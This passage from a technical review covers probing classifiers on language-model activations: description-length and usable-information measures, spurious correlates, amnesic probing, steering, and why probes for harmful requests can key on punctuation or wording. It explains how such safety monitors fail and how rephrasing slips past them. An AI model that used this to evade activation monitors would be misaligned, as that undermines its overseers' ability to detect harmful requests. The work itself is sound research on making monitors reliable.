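| Labels sent | Real property: probability of correct label | Bits | Arbitrary labels: probability of correct label | Bits |
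|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 0.50 | 100 | 0.50 | 100 |
| 101–200 | 0.80 | 32 | 0.50 | 100 |
| 201–400 | 0.90 | 30 | 0.60 | 147 |
| 401–800 | 0.95 | 30 | 0.80 | 129 |
| Total | | 192 | | 476 |

Sending the labels without a probe would take 800 bits. Both probes might reach the same accuracy after training on all 800 examples, but the code for the arbitrary labels is about two and a half times as long because the probe trained on them needed more examples to become useful.

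Voita and Titov repeated the part-of-speech experiment with a probe that had two large hidden layers. On ELMo's context-free word vectors, accuracy was higher for the random tags (96.3%) than for the real ones (93.7%), so selectivity was negative. But the online code was 302 kilobits long for the random tags and 173 for the real ones. Across ten probe designs at this layer, accuracy was higher for the random tags in eight, while the code was shorter for the real tags in all ten.

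They also tried a code in which Alice sends the probe's weights, with training that removes units the probe doesn't need. For the first recurrent layer, each probe started with two hidden layers of 1,000 units. Training left 55 and 35 units in the probe for the real tags, and 272 and 260 in the probe for the random tags. The results from the two codes mostly agreed, which suggests that needing few examples and needing a small probe are signs of the same regularity in the activations.

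Code length also separates trained from untrained models more clearly than accuracy does. In a second set of part-of-speech experiments, randomizing the layers above ELMo's word vectors reduced accuracy at the first layer from 97.8% to 95.7%, but lengthened the online code from 192 to 294 kilobits. An exception occurred when probes had to decide whether two phrases refer to the same thing. At the second layer, the code that includes the weights was slightly shorter for the random model (54.3 kilobits) than for the trained model (56.8 kilobits), although the trained model gave higher accuracy.

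### An objection from information theory

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, rejected the idea that researchers should restrict their probes. They treat probing as estimating the mutual information between the label T and the activation R:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

Here H(T) is the uncertainty about the label in bits, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains once one knows the activation. A probe's expected cross-entropy loss, in bits, is never below H(T | R). Subtracting this loss from H(T) gives a lower bound on the information the activation carries about the label, and a probe with lower loss gives a tighter bound. For English part-of-speech tags, H(T) was 3.61 bits and the best probe on BERT had a loss of 0.23 bits, so the estimate was 3.38 bits. By this reasoning, one should always use the best probe, even if it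 is complex.

The same framework undermines probing altogether, because it implies that a model's activations for a whole sentence contain exactly as much information about the label as the sentence does. This assumes that different sentences always produce different activations, which is almost certainly true. The model computes its activations from the sentence S by a fixed function f, and processing data can't add information about the label T, so I(T; f(S)) ≤ I(T; S). Under the assumption, f has an inverse that recovers the sentence from the activations. Applying it can't add information either, so I(T; S) ≤ I(T; f(S)), and the two quantities are equal.

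For any model that keeps sentences distinct, including a random one, a perfect probe with unlimited data would measure only how well the text determines the label, which is a property of the language rather than the model.

Real probes can miss much of the information in a model's activations. Pimentel and colleagues compared BERT with fastText, which gives each word the same vector in every context. BERT's activations should be at least as informative, but the estimates of information were higher for BERT in only five of eleven languages. In Basque, BERT appeared to contain 0.06 bits less than fastText, because the probes couldn't learn everything from a finite training set.

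Pimentel and colleagues also criticized control tasks. The ideal solution to a control task is a lookup table that stores each word's label and guesses the most common label for new words. Selectivity therefore favours probes that memorize poorly, although knowing individual words is a large part of knowing a language.

### Usable information

The main reply is that probing should measure how easily a probe can extract information. An encrypted document contains as much information about its topic as the original, but the original is much more useful to a reader without the key. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) uses this example to argue that mutual information is the wrong target. A language model adds no information, but it can still be useful by making a property easier to predict. Pimentel and colleagues had themselves acknowledged this possibility and called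 for a rigorous definition of ease of extraction.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, had already proposed a suitable quantity. One first chooses a family V of allowed probes, such as all linear ones. The remaining uncertainty H_V(Y | R) is the lowest expected loss, in bits, that any probe in V can achieve when predicting the label Y from R. The usable information is

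I_V(R → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | R)

where H_V(Y) is the lowest loss without access to R. If V contains every possible function, this equals ordinary mutual information. With a restricted family, computation can create usable information.

In the earlier example, the label indicates whether facts A and B agree. If all four combinations are equally likely, the mutual information between the pair (A, B) and the label is one bit, because the pair determines the label completely. The usable information for linear probes is zero. A linear probe can classify three of the four points correctly, but its error on the fourth adds more bits of loss than its correct answers remove, so it does best by giving every point a probability of 0.5. If a later layer computes the product A·B and adds it to the activation, a linear probe can read the label directly, and the usable information rises to one bit while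 the mutual information stays the same.

Under this definition, a probe result depends on V, so researchers need a reason to choose a particular family. A developer who plans to deploy a linear monitor has a reason to choose linear functions, because the monitor can use only information that a linear function can extract.

Hewitt and colleagues also introduced conditional probing, which measures what an activation adds to a baseline such as the plain word vector. It trains one probe on the word vector alone and another on the word vector joined to the activation, then takes the difference in their scores. Testing the activation by itself can miss what it adds. Suppose an activation records the part of speech only for ambiguous words such as "love". Most words aren't ambiguous, so a probe on the activation would score worse than one on the word vector, and subtracting the scores would wrongly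 suggest that the activation contributes nothing.

They applied this to ELMo's two recurrent layers. Hewitt and Liang had suspected that the apparent difference between the layers was partly due to word identity. With simple subtraction, the first layer had 0.20 bits more usable information about parts of speech than the word vectors, and the second had 0.16 bits more. With conditional probing, the figures were 0.22 and 0.20. About half of the second layer's apparent disadvantage came from losing information that was already in the word vectors.

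### Control tasks depend on the model too

Hewitt and Liang intended control accuracy to measure what the probe can learn by itself. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), Li, Cotterell and Sachan found that control accuracy also depends strongly on the activations. They compared ordinary probes with a method that places a series of trained vectors before the text and has the model itself output the label. They tested both methods on GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and on a copy with random weights.

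| Method | Real tags, trained model | Control tags, trained model | Real tags, random model | Control tags, random model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 89.6% | 48.8% | 38.8% | 35.8% |
| Hidden-layer probe | 94.0% | 69.6% | 47.9% | 45.7% |
| Prompting | 94.3% | 74.5% | 13.1% | 7.7% |

On the random model, prompting performed close to a classifier that always picks the most common tag, while the other methods did much better. So prompting may not be the method that learns the most by itself, even though it had the lowest selectivity on the trained model, at 19.8 points compared with 40.8 for logistic regression. If control accuracy measured only a method's ability to memorize, it should have been similar on both models.

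This is probably because trained activations make it easier to recognize words, which the control task requires. In Hewitt and Liang's experiment, the untrained network gave higher control accuracy than the trained layers, but it kept ELMo's trained word vectors, whereas GPT-2's random copy did not. Selectivity is therefore most useful for comparing probes on the same activations, since a difference between two layers or models may come from how clearly each one encodes word identity.

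### Real features that accompany the label

Testing a probe with random labels can reveal memorization, but not whether the probe relies on a real feature that happens to correlate with the label. Suppose every harmful prompt in a dataset ends with a question mark and no harmless one does. A linear probe can learn to detect the question mark from a few examples. It will have high accuracy and a short description length, and its accuracy will fall to chance when the labels are shuffled, as it would for a probe that detects harm.

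*Knowing Before Answering* (2026) reports a shuffled-label control for probes that sort the evidence available to a model into three categories. Across 13 models, accuracy was 69% to 91% with the real labels and averaged 33% with shuffled ones. The paper concludes that the probes depend on meaningful labels. The results do show that the activations are related to the labels, but any feature correlated with the categories could explain this.

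Training a classifier on the text alone can show how much such features might explain. In *From Encoding to Generation* (2026), the best linear probe identified which of ten emotions a text described with 63.6% accuracy. With shuffled labels, accuracy was 10.6%, close to the 10% expected from guessing. But a classifier based on weighted word counts reached 54.6%, so word counts alone could account for more than four-fifths of the probe's advantage over chance. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* likewise uses a text classifier, based on short character sequences, alongside its shuffled-label control.

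*Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) uses both controls in a method for detecting benchmark contamination, which occurs when a model has trained on the questions later used to test it. A probe is trained to separate suspected training items from items the model has supposedly never seen. Braun requires one control with random labels and another with the strongest classifier that can be built from surface differences between the two sets. This classifier combines averaged word vectors, character sequences, simple statistics such as length and punctuation, and the text's probability under an unrelated language model.

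On WikiMIA, a common dataset for this purpose, the surface classifier reached about 86% accuracy without using the model under test. The supposed training items are older Wikipedia texts than the others, so the two groups differ in topic and vocabulary. A probe could separate them without detecting memory of the training data, and the random-label control wouldn't reveal this. Braun therefore gives no verdict on WikiMIA. On two better-matched pairs of sets from the Pile, a public training corpus, the surface classifier scored between 49% and 52%.

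Subtracting the surface classifier's accuracy from the probe's doesn't solve the problem. Braun varied the number of features in the surface classifier in simulations without contamination. A test based on the largest difference at any layer gave a false alarm 3% of the time with 96 features and 99% of the time with 1,200. The larger classifier had more weights to estimate from the same data, so its accuracy fell and the probe looked better by comparison.

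Braun instead compares how the probe's accuracy changes across layers with how it changes for two groups of unseen items. He tested this on models that other researchers had deliberately trained on test questions, repeating each question 7 or 50 times. In one of four comparisons, the method seemed to detect the contamination (p = 0.0075). After Braun accounted for random variation in the baseline, the p-value rose to 0.0745, so the method failed to detect the known contamination.

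## How does a probe come to read the wrong feature?

Training a probe finds the weights with the lowest loss, and any feature that predicts the label lowers the loss, even if it isn't the property the label is meant to mark. Collecting more data reduces overfitting, because chance patterns differ from one sample to the next, but it doesn't help with a spurious correlate that is present in every sample from the same source.

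### A target and a correlate

Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first carries the target feature, with an average of +1 in positive examples and −1 in negative ones. The second carries a correlate, with averages of +2 and −2. Each coordinate has independent Gaussian noise with variance 1. In the training data, the correlate always matches the label.

Both coordinates are equally noisy, so the best linear probe weights them in proportion to the gap between their class averages:

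s(x) = x₁ + 2x₂

Positive examples score 1 + 2·2 = 5 on average, and negative ones score −5. The noise in the score has a standard deviation of √(1² + 2²), or about 2.24, so the accuracy is Φ(5/2.24), or about 99%. A probe that ignored the correlate and used only the target would reach Φ(1), or 84%.

If the correlate has the wrong sign in a positive example, the average score is 1 − 2·2 = −3, and the probe classifies only Φ(−3/2.24), or 9%, of such examples correctly. If the correlate is independent of the label, it has the wrong sign in half of the examples, and overall accuracy is 54%.

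| Correlate in the test data | Accuracy | AUROC | Accuracy using the target alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the label | 99% | Above 0.99 | 84% |
| Independent of the label | 54% | 0.63 | 84% |
| Reversed | 9% | 0.03 | 84% |

Held-out data from the same source as the training data falls in the first row, however much of it there is.

A probe that had learned only noise would get about 50% on balanced data, and a badly placed threshold would also push accuracy towards 50%. To be wrong 91% of the time, the probe must respond to something related to the label. Unless someone swapped the labels by mistake, the likely cause is a feature whose correlation with the label has reversed.

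Training examples that break the correlation help some types of probe more than others. Suppose the correlate disagrees with the label in 10% of the training examples. The difference-of-means direction only moves from (1, 2) to (1, 1.6), and its accuracy when the correlate is independent of the label rises from 54% to 55%. The corrected direction Σ⁻¹(μ⁺ − μ⁻) moves to (1, 0.66) and has 69% accuracy, because the exceptions make the correlate more variable within each class.

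### When the target alone would be enough

In this example, the correlated feature made the probe more accurate. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proves that a probe can use other features even when they don't improve its accuracy.

In a simplified case, an activation splits neatly into coordinates z_p, which depend on the concept, and z_m, which don't, and z_p alone separates the training examples perfectly. Training finds the boundary with the largest margin, meaning the greatest distance to the nearest training examples, as logistic regression nearly does with very weak regularization. The ideal probe uses only z_p. But if z_m also separates the positives from the negatives among the few examples nearest to the ideal probe's boundary, the trained probe will give z_m some weight.

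For example, suppose z_p and z_m are single numbers. Nearly all positive examples lie at (z_p, z_m) = (3, −0.5) and nearly all negative ones at (−3, 0.5), but one positive lies at (1, 0.5) and one negative at (−1, −0.5). The ideal direction (1, 0) has a margin of 1. Tilting it to (1, 0.5) increases the margin to 1.12, so training produces the tilted direction. A higher z_m now raises the probe's score for the positive class, although z_m is negative in nearly all positive examples. The probe would misclassify a new positive example at (1, −3). A strong penalty on large weights makes the probe depend less on the examples nearest the boundary, but it then picks up correlations in the dataset as a whole.

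Kumar and colleagues also propose a spuriousness score. It uses only the examples in which the usual correlation breaks:

ψ = |1 − A / A*|

Here A is the probe's accuracy on these examples, and A* is the accuracy of a clean probe on the same examples. The clean probe is trained on data in which the correlated label has only one value, so that label can't help it. In the example with two coordinates, A is 9% and A* is 84%, so ψ is 0.89. A score of 0 means the probe does as well as the clean one. The calculation requires labels for the correlate, so it can only test for a correlate that someone already suspects.

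### Which feature a probe follows

When two features always agree in the training data, the labels can't determine which one the probe should follow. For a difference-of-means probe, a short calculation predicts the outcome. Suppose feature A moves the average activation by +u or −u from a common centre, and feature B moves it by +v or −v. The two agree in training, so the probe's direction is proportional to u + v. A test example with A but not B lies at u − v on average, and its score is

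(u + v)·(u − v) = ‖u‖² − ‖v‖²

The probe follows whichever feature moves the activations further. In the two-coordinate example, the average score is 1² − 2² = −3, as found above.

Experiments from 2026 tested this with 37 features of text, including language, tone, harmful advice and lying. In one test, researchers trained classifiers to separate Spanish code from English prose, then gave them Spanish prose and English code. The classifiers sorted these passages by language. The researchers ran 1,326 such tests on Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, using linear probes on activations averaged over each passage. They then gave each feature a single strength, similar to a chess rating, so that the difference between two strengths predicted how strongly a probe would favor one feature over the other. The strengths predicted the favored feature in 96.5% of the pairs left out of the fitting. A feature's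 strength closely tracked how far it moved the average activation, as the calculation suggests.

Language and leetspeak (spelling with digits in place of letters) were among the strongest features. Lying, harmfulness and sycophancy were among the weakest, so a probe for one of these is especially likely to follow something else in its training data, such as alarming keywords in a set of harmful requests. Exaggerating the weaker feature, for instance by making every sentence in a passage false, barely helped. It moved the probe's log-odds towards that feature by only 0.22 on average, while the winning margins were often between 5 and 20, and it changed the outcome in one of 663 contests. Naming the intended feature in the prompt also did little for probes, although it usually worked when the researchers fine-tuned the whole model as a classifier.

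When examples of a third combination were added, such as Spanish prose labelled as prose, the classifier followed the intended feature on the fourth combination in 69% of pairs. It failed mostly when the difference in strength was large, often with lying and other safety-related behaviours. AI agents did most of this work. The researchers thought it more likely than not that at least one conclusion was wrong, but they were about 80% confident in the overall picture.

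### Measuring whether a direction matches its concept

In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained probes on ResNet-50 for 148 kinds of object, such as horses and cars, with 50 positive and 50 negative images for each. To show that accuracy is a poor measure of what a probe has learned, they also trained probes on images that did not contain the object. For horses, they collected 50 images without horses that an ordinary probe had wrongly flagged, then trained a second probe to separate these false positives from ordinary negative images.

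When Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues tested both kinds of probe on real horses and other objects, the ordinary probes averaged 81% accuracy and the second probes 74%. The average cosine between the two probes' directions was 0.62, compared with 0.44 between the directions for sinks and toilets, which often appear in similar scenes. The researchers conclude that much of an ordinary probe's accuracy comes from spurious correlations.

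The comparison doesn't fully support this conclusion. Even a probe that responds only to the target coordinate in the earlier example would produce false positives, because some negative examples have a high target coordinate by chance. A second probe trained on those false positives would also learn the target direction, and would score well without any spurious correlate. The experiment does show that a probe can reach 74% without any examples of its concept.

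Their other measures are more direct. Hard accuracy is a probe's accuracy after they replace the background of each test image with a random one that doesn't contain the object. A linear probe's score is a sum over positions in the image, and the segmentation score is the share of the positive contributions that comes from inside the object's outline. They also trained probes to match that outline instead of the label for the whole image, and trained versions of each probe that use the same weights at every position.

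| Probe | Ordinary accuracy | Hard accuracy | Segmentation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 80.4% | 53.5% | 14% |
| Logistic regression | 82.9% | 55.1% | 16% |
| Logistic regression, same weights everywhere | 84.8% | 57.1% | 19% |
| Trained on outlines | 63.3% | 59.0% | 23% |
| Trained on outlines, same weights everywhere | 72.8% | 60.7% | 23% |

With random backgrounds, the standard probes were only slightly better than guessing. Part of the drop may occur because pasting an object onto a random scene can confuse the network as well as the probe. But the probes trained on outlines lost much less accuracy on the same images, so reliance on the background probably explains much of the difference. The two probes trained on outlines had the lowest ordinary accuracy but the highest hard accuracy. Visualizations also suggested that the standard probes relied on the background.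 Probes for buildings often responded to the upper corners of the image, perhaps because sky there indicates an outdoor scene.

More training data made logistic regression more accurate but did not improve the difference-of-means probes. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues attribute this to averaging, which gives a few exceptions little influence, as in the example where 10% of the data broke the correlation.

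The last measure is robustness to changes that leave the object in place, such as flipping the image or adding noise. If Δ is the resulting change in the activation and w has length 1, the robustness is the average of 1 − |w·Δ|/‖Δ‖. The probes scored between 0.91 and 1.00, but we can conclude little from these scores alone, because a random direction in a space of 4,096 dimensions would score about 0.99. Such a direction is almost perpendicular to any given change.

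### Sparse autoencoders as a check on datasets

Measuring hard accuracy requires knowing which correlate to remove. Sparse autoencoders might help find unknown correlates. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few items, called latents, from a large learned dictionary. Researchers can describe each latent by looking at the texts that activate it, so they might be able to see what a probe built on latents depends on.

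Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this idea on 113 datasets, mostly with Gemma-2-9B. In one dataset, the task was to distinguish human text from ChatGPT text. A single sparse autoencoder latent achieved an AUROC of 0.82, but it responded mainly to full stops and other punctuation. They then found that the AI texts in the dataset were more likely to end in a full stop and the human texts in a space. In another dataset, the task was to identify headlines from Obama's presidency, and the best latent, with an AUROC of 0.78, seemed to respond to strings of numbers.

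An ordinary linear probe can expose the punctuation problem just as well as a sparse autoencoder can. Kantamneni and colleagues ran their logistic regression probe over 2.8 million tokens of general text and found that the highest-scoring tokens were mostly punctuation.

The latents also helped reveal bad labels in CoLA, a standard dataset of sentences that linguists marked as grammatical or ungrammatical. One latent often classified sentences labelled "grammatical" as ungrammatical, and many of them were in fact ungrammatical. Logistic regression found similar cases. Kantamneni and colleagues then used three language models to judge 1,000 sentences, and the majority verdict differed from the label for 25% of them. Human judges had disagreed with 13% of the labels in an earlier check, so some of the 25% may be errors by the models. When they trained classifiers on the original labels and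 tested them on the apparently mislabelled sentences, the single latent did considerably better than logistic regression. The methods were about equally accurate on the full test set.

A probe can also fail on new data without relying on a spurious feature. One latent responded to the right phrase, "living room", but only in English. Its AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.64 when the text was translated into French. When Kantamneni and colleagues removed latents that a language model judged irrelevant to the task, the AUROC on shifted data rose by 0.02 in one case and 0.05 in another, much less than the shift had lowered it.

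Researchers disagree about what these results imply. Marks, who co-wrote *The Geometry of Truth*, argued in an online discussion that interpretability is mainly useful here for removing a known correlate when no labelled data separates it from the intended feature. His example was a set of biographies in which gender correlates with profession. He and his colleagues had removed the gender-related latents by hand, though he acknowledged that deleting gendered words also worked well on this task. Another participant doubted that this situation would arise often, since researchers could put the same effort into collecting the missing data.

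### Does intervention settle the matter?

A different approach is to change the activation along the probe's direction and see whether the model behaves differently. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, removed information about grammar from BERT's activations and measured how well BERT could still predict words. To remove a direction w, one subtracts the part of the activation that lies along it:

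x′ = x − (w·x / ‖w‖²) w

Other directions may still encode the property, so Elazar and colleagues trained a new linear classifier on the remaining representation, removed its directions too, and repeated this until a new linear classifier could do no better than always choosing the most common label. This method is called iterative nullspace projection.

The experiment had two controls. The first removed the same number of random directions, because any large change might harm the model. The second supplied the correct labels again and retrained the output layer, to test whether losing the property could explain the damage.

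BERT originally predicted 94% of words correctly. A probe could identify coarse parts of speech with 92% accuracy, and removing that information lowered BERT's word prediction accuracy to 62%, while removing random directions lowered it to 90%. A probe could also identify the starts of phrases with 85% accuracy, but removing that information left word prediction accuracy at 94%. Across six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the effect of removal, though six is a small sample.

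The null result for phrases shows that the final prediction step didn't need the information that linear classifiers could find in those activations. BERT may still have used phrase boundaries in earlier layers, as Elazar and colleagues point out. When researchers remove a property from an earlier layer, later layers may also recover it from a nonlinear trace that the linear method missed.

A positive result also has problems, because removing one property can damage others. Removing grammatical relations meant removing up to 738 directions from a 768-dimensional space. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment with more precise methods. Mean projection removes one direction per class, the difference between that class's mean and the mean of all other examples. LEACE, a related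 method, is proven to remove all linear information about the property. The table gives BERT's word-prediction accuracy after each removal.

| Removed from the activations | Grammatical relations | Fine parts of speech | Coarse parts of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94.1% | 94.1% | 94.1% |
| Property, by iterative projection | 8.7% | 14.6% | 73.0% |
| As many random directions | 4.7% | 4.9% | 90.2% |
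| Property, by mean projection | 79.5% | 65.4% | 86.9% |
| As many random directions | 94.0% | 93.9% | 94.1% |
| Property, by LEACE | 86.8% | 71.0% | 90.2% |
| As many random directions | 93.7% | 94.0% | 94.0% |

With iterative projection, removing random directions did more damage than removing the targeted ones in two of the three cases, so those results can't show that BERT uses the property. The other two methods passed this control every time. Their results also suggest that removing grammatical relations lowers performance by 7 to 15 percentage points, rather than the about 85 that iterative projection implied.

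But greater precision doesn't solve the problem of correlates. In the example with two coordinates, the probe's direction is (1, 2). Removing it changes the first coordinate to (4x₁ − 2x₂)/5 and the second to (x₂ − 2x₁)/5. When the target and the correlate agree, both new coordinates average zero in each class, so a model that used only the target would fall to chance, and so would one that used only the correlate. A researcher who believed the probe had found the target would conclude in both cases that the model uses the target.

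Kumar and colleagues demonstrated this error on real text. They trained classifiers that didn't use a given concept, then removed the concept by iterative projection, which should have had no effect. One classifier detected whether two sentences contradict each other, and the removed concept was the presence of negation words. Whenever negation correlated with contradiction in the data used for the removal, the classifier's accuracy eventually fell to chance. Someone using amnesic probing would wrongly conclude from this drop that the classifier had relied on negation.

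Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, measured how completely an intervention changes the target property and how well it leaves other properties alone. A null result means little if the target property changed only partly, and a positive result means little if other properties changed too. They combined the two scores in a harmonic mean, so an intervention that scores 0.9 on the first and 0.3 on the second gets 0.45 overall. They measured both with separate probes trained on data in which the properties were independent.

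One study tested interventions on BERT's ability to match verbs with singular or plural subjects. No method was reliable at every layer, but methods that changed a singular subject's activation to look plural were much more reliable than methods that tried to erase the distinction. The reliability scores still depend on probes, but these probes had less opportunity to learn a spurious correlation than a probe trained on ordinary text.

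### Directions that detect but don't control

Researchers can also steer a model by adding a direction to its activations. A direction can detect a property very well and still have little effect when added. Suppose the model's next step depends on the activation x only through r·x, for some direction r. Adding αw to x, where w is the probe's direction, changes r·x by α(r·w). If w is perpendicular to r, this change is zero, however well w·x separates the two classes.

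In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma-2-2B-it about real places and invented ones, such as the capital of "Norlandia". From layer 5 onwards, a linear probe separated the two kinds of question with an AUROC of 1.000, yet the model made up answers to about 70% of the questions about invented places. Adding the difference-of-means direction was meant to make the model refuse more often, but it refused less often. This direction was nearly orthogonal (cosine −0.06) to one they built from the model's output weights for words that typically begin a refusal.

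The score is perfect partly because the task is easy, since invented names look unusual. Before the model had computed anything, the length of the name's input vector classified 83% of cases correctly. Galeone and colleagues reply that one part of the model also separated obscure real places from well-known ones with an AUROC of 0.993, which suggests it tracks familiarity and not just odd spelling.

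For another behaviour, a single direction worked for both detection and steering. Gemma normally wraps JSON, a data format, in code-block markers. The difference between the row of output weights for an opening brace and the row for the marker distinguished wrapped from unwrapped output. Adding this direction removed the markers every time, while none of 100 random directions had any effect. But a direction built from the activations for wrapped and unwrapped output was almost perpendicular to it. Researchers therefore can't use the angle between a detecting direction and a steering direction to predict whether a behaviour is steerable.

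Noise can also make cosines small. Two noisy estimates of the same direction can be nearly perpendicular, as with the teams that each had 100 examples per class. *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) reports average absolute cosines of only 0.025 to 0.037 between directions that detect an emphasis on particular values and directions that produce it. Without knowing how stable each direction is, one can't tell how much of the difference between them is due to noise.

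Probes that detect a feature equally well can also differ in how well they steer the model. In *Detecting and Steering LLMs' Empathy in Action* (2025), probes at two layers of a Qwen model both had an AUROC of 1.0, but steering succeeded 58% of the time at layer 12 and 75% at layer 16.

Successful steering doesn't show that a direction is free of correlated features. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues tested whether small movements along their "dog" directions would raise ResNet-50's predictions for dog breeds. The movements raised them about 70% of the time, compared with about 50% for most unrelated classes. This held for every type of probe they tried, including those that did little better than chance once the backgrounds changed.

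## Do probes for harmful requests read more than the words?

Researchers who train probes to detect harmful requests usually take the harmful prompts from a safety benchmark and the harmless ones from a general collection of instructions, so the two groups also differ in vocabulary, phrasing and punctuation. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) compared AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful instructions, with Alpaca, a set of general ones. Every AdvBench prompt ended in a punctuation mark, but only 0.1% of the Alpaca prompts did, so a classifier given only the final punctuation reached an AUROC above 0.99. A probe trained on these prompts could do equally well without responding to harm.

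### Near-perfect probes that miss new harmful prompts

In *False Sense of Security* (2025, published by the Association for Computational Linguistics in 2026), Wang, Wei and colleagues made the best-known case that such probes depend on wording. They trained probes on last-token activations from the last layer of seven Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. Most of the probes were support vector machines, which choose the boundary with the widest margin between the classes. For each probe, they combined one harmful and one harmless dataset and held out 20% of the prompts. The probes classified more than 98% of the held-out prompts correctly.

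They then trained probes on Alpaca and one of two sets of harmful questions, BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions, and tested them on three datasets not used in training. Dolly contains harmless prompts, while HarmBench and AdvBench contain harmful ones. The table converts some of the reported accuracies into the share of prompts each probe flagged as harmful.

| Model | Harmful training set | Dolly (harmless) | HarmBench (harmful) | AdvBench (harmful) |
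|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | BeaverTailsEval | 20.8% | 16.5% | 21.7% |
| Gemma-3-27B | ForbiddenQuestions | 10.2% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | BeaverTailsEval | 14.0% | 29.0% | 41.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ForbiddenQuestions | 5.8% | 7.5% | 15.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | BeaverTailsEval | 12.4% | 21.0% | 36.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | ForbiddenQuestions | 5.2% | 2.5% | 6.9% |

No probe on any model caught more than 31% of HarmBench or 44% of AdvBench. Wang and colleagues got similar results from the first, middle and last layers, and from models with and without instruction tuning.

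To find out what the probes had learned, the researchers first trained naive Bayes classifiers, which add up evidence from single words or short word sequences. Their accuracy on held-out prompts from the training datasets ranged from 84% to 100% and was usually above 95%. A classifier can therefore do well on these datasets using wording alone, but this doesn't show that the probes relied on wording.

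Next, they had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of prompts while keeping their structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Probes trained on the original prompts flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless rewrites as harmful. GPT-4o then rephrased the rewrites without changing their meaning, and the probes classified 83% to 100% of the new versions as harmless. For Llama-3.1-8B and HarmBench, accuracy rose from 21% on the first rewrites to 98% on the rephrased ones.

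Wang and colleagues also tested the probes on XSTest's safe prompts, which are harmless requests that contain alarming words. The probes flagged 40% to 80% of them as harmful. When the researchers asked three of the models directly whether prompts were harmful, the models answered correctly 96.5% to 100% of the time on four of the datasets. The models could evidently distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones, but the probes' directions did not reliably separate the two.

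### What these accuracies leave open

Dolly, HarmBench and AdvBench each contain only one class, so the accuracy on each depends on where the threshold lies. As the earlier example with shifted scores showed, a probe can catch nothing and still rank harmful prompts above harmless ones. Wang and colleagues report no AUROC, but their figures do limit what it could be. If a probe flags a share f of the harmless prompts and a share t of the harmful ones, its AUROC satisfies

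t(1 − f) ≤ AUROC ≤ 1 − f(1 − t)

The Llama-3.1-8B probe trained on BeaverTailsEval flags 14% of Dolly prompts (f = 0.14) and 41.7% of AdvBench prompts (t = 0.417) as harmful. Given only these two rates, its AUROC for separating the two datasets could be anything from 0.36 to 0.92.

A moved threshold can't explain everything, however. If all the scores had shifted by the same amount and the ranking had stayed good, the probes would still have flagged harmful prompts more often than harmless ones. But in 9 of the 14 combinations of model and training set, they flagged the harmless Dolly prompts more often than the harmful HarmBench prompts. The probes may have partly learned to separate questions from instructions, since the harmful training prompts were questions and the Alpaca prompts were mostly instructions. Such probes would place HarmBench and AdvBench on the harmless side, because both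 consist mostly of instructions. Probes at the first layer, where the model has done little processing, already reached 94% to 98% accuracy on held-out prompts. This also suggests that a simple feature, such as a final question mark, was enough to separate the two classes.

The rewriting experiment has a similar limitation. All the harmless training prompts came from Alpaca or Dolly, so none had a safety benchmark's phrasing. Harm and phrasing therefore always occurred together in the training data, like the target and the correlate in the two-feature example. The result shows that probes trained this way respond strongly to phrasing. It doesn't show that they are insensitive to harm, because an original prompt might still score higher than its rewrite when both are above the threshold. The AUROC between originals and rewrites would measure how often this ordering holds. It would also help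 to rephrase harmful prompts while keeping the harm, then check whether the probes still flag them.

Other probes have transferred much better. After removing the prompts' final punctuation, Llorente-Saguer fitted a direction to 100 AdvBench and 100 Alpaca prompts in each of 12 models with 0.5 to 1.3 billion parameters. The directions distinguished harmful prompts in HarmBench and JailbreakBench, neither of which was used in training, from other Alpaca prompts with an average AUROC of 0.96. The result may differ so much from that of Wang and colleagues because the training prompts were instructions, like most of the test prompts.

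The same directions separated the harmful datasets from the safe XSTest prompts, which contain alarming words, with an average AUROC of 0.975 to 0.998. But the XSTest prompts probably also differ from the harmful ones in form, which would make this weaker evidence against a keyword shortcut than it seems. For all three harmful datasets, the AUROC was higher against XSTest than against Alpaca, even though Alpaca's prompts should be easier to recognize as harmless. Llorente-Saguer compared the directions with several large safety classifiers but not with a simple classifier trained on the same text, so we can't tell how much of the separation comes from form.

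In *Latent Safety Probes*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared probes for harmful requests with a classifier based on weighted word counts. On prompts from an outside source, the probes had AUROCs of 0.873 to 0.886, while the classifier had 0.607. They also trained probes to predict, from the prompt alone, whether a model's answer would be unsafe. Among harmful requests alone, such a probe had an AUROC of 0.973 on Llama-3.1-8B. A probe that only distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones couldn't do this, although a request's wording may also affect whether the model answers it.

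### Prompts that share their alarming words

XSTest can help test whether a probe reads more than the words, because its safe and unsafe prompts use the same alarming words. It has 250 safe prompts of ten types, such as figurative language and historical events, and 200 unsafe prompts that contrast with them. A classifier that only looks for "kill" can't separate "How can I kill a Python process?", which is safe, from "How can I kill a person?", which is unsafe.

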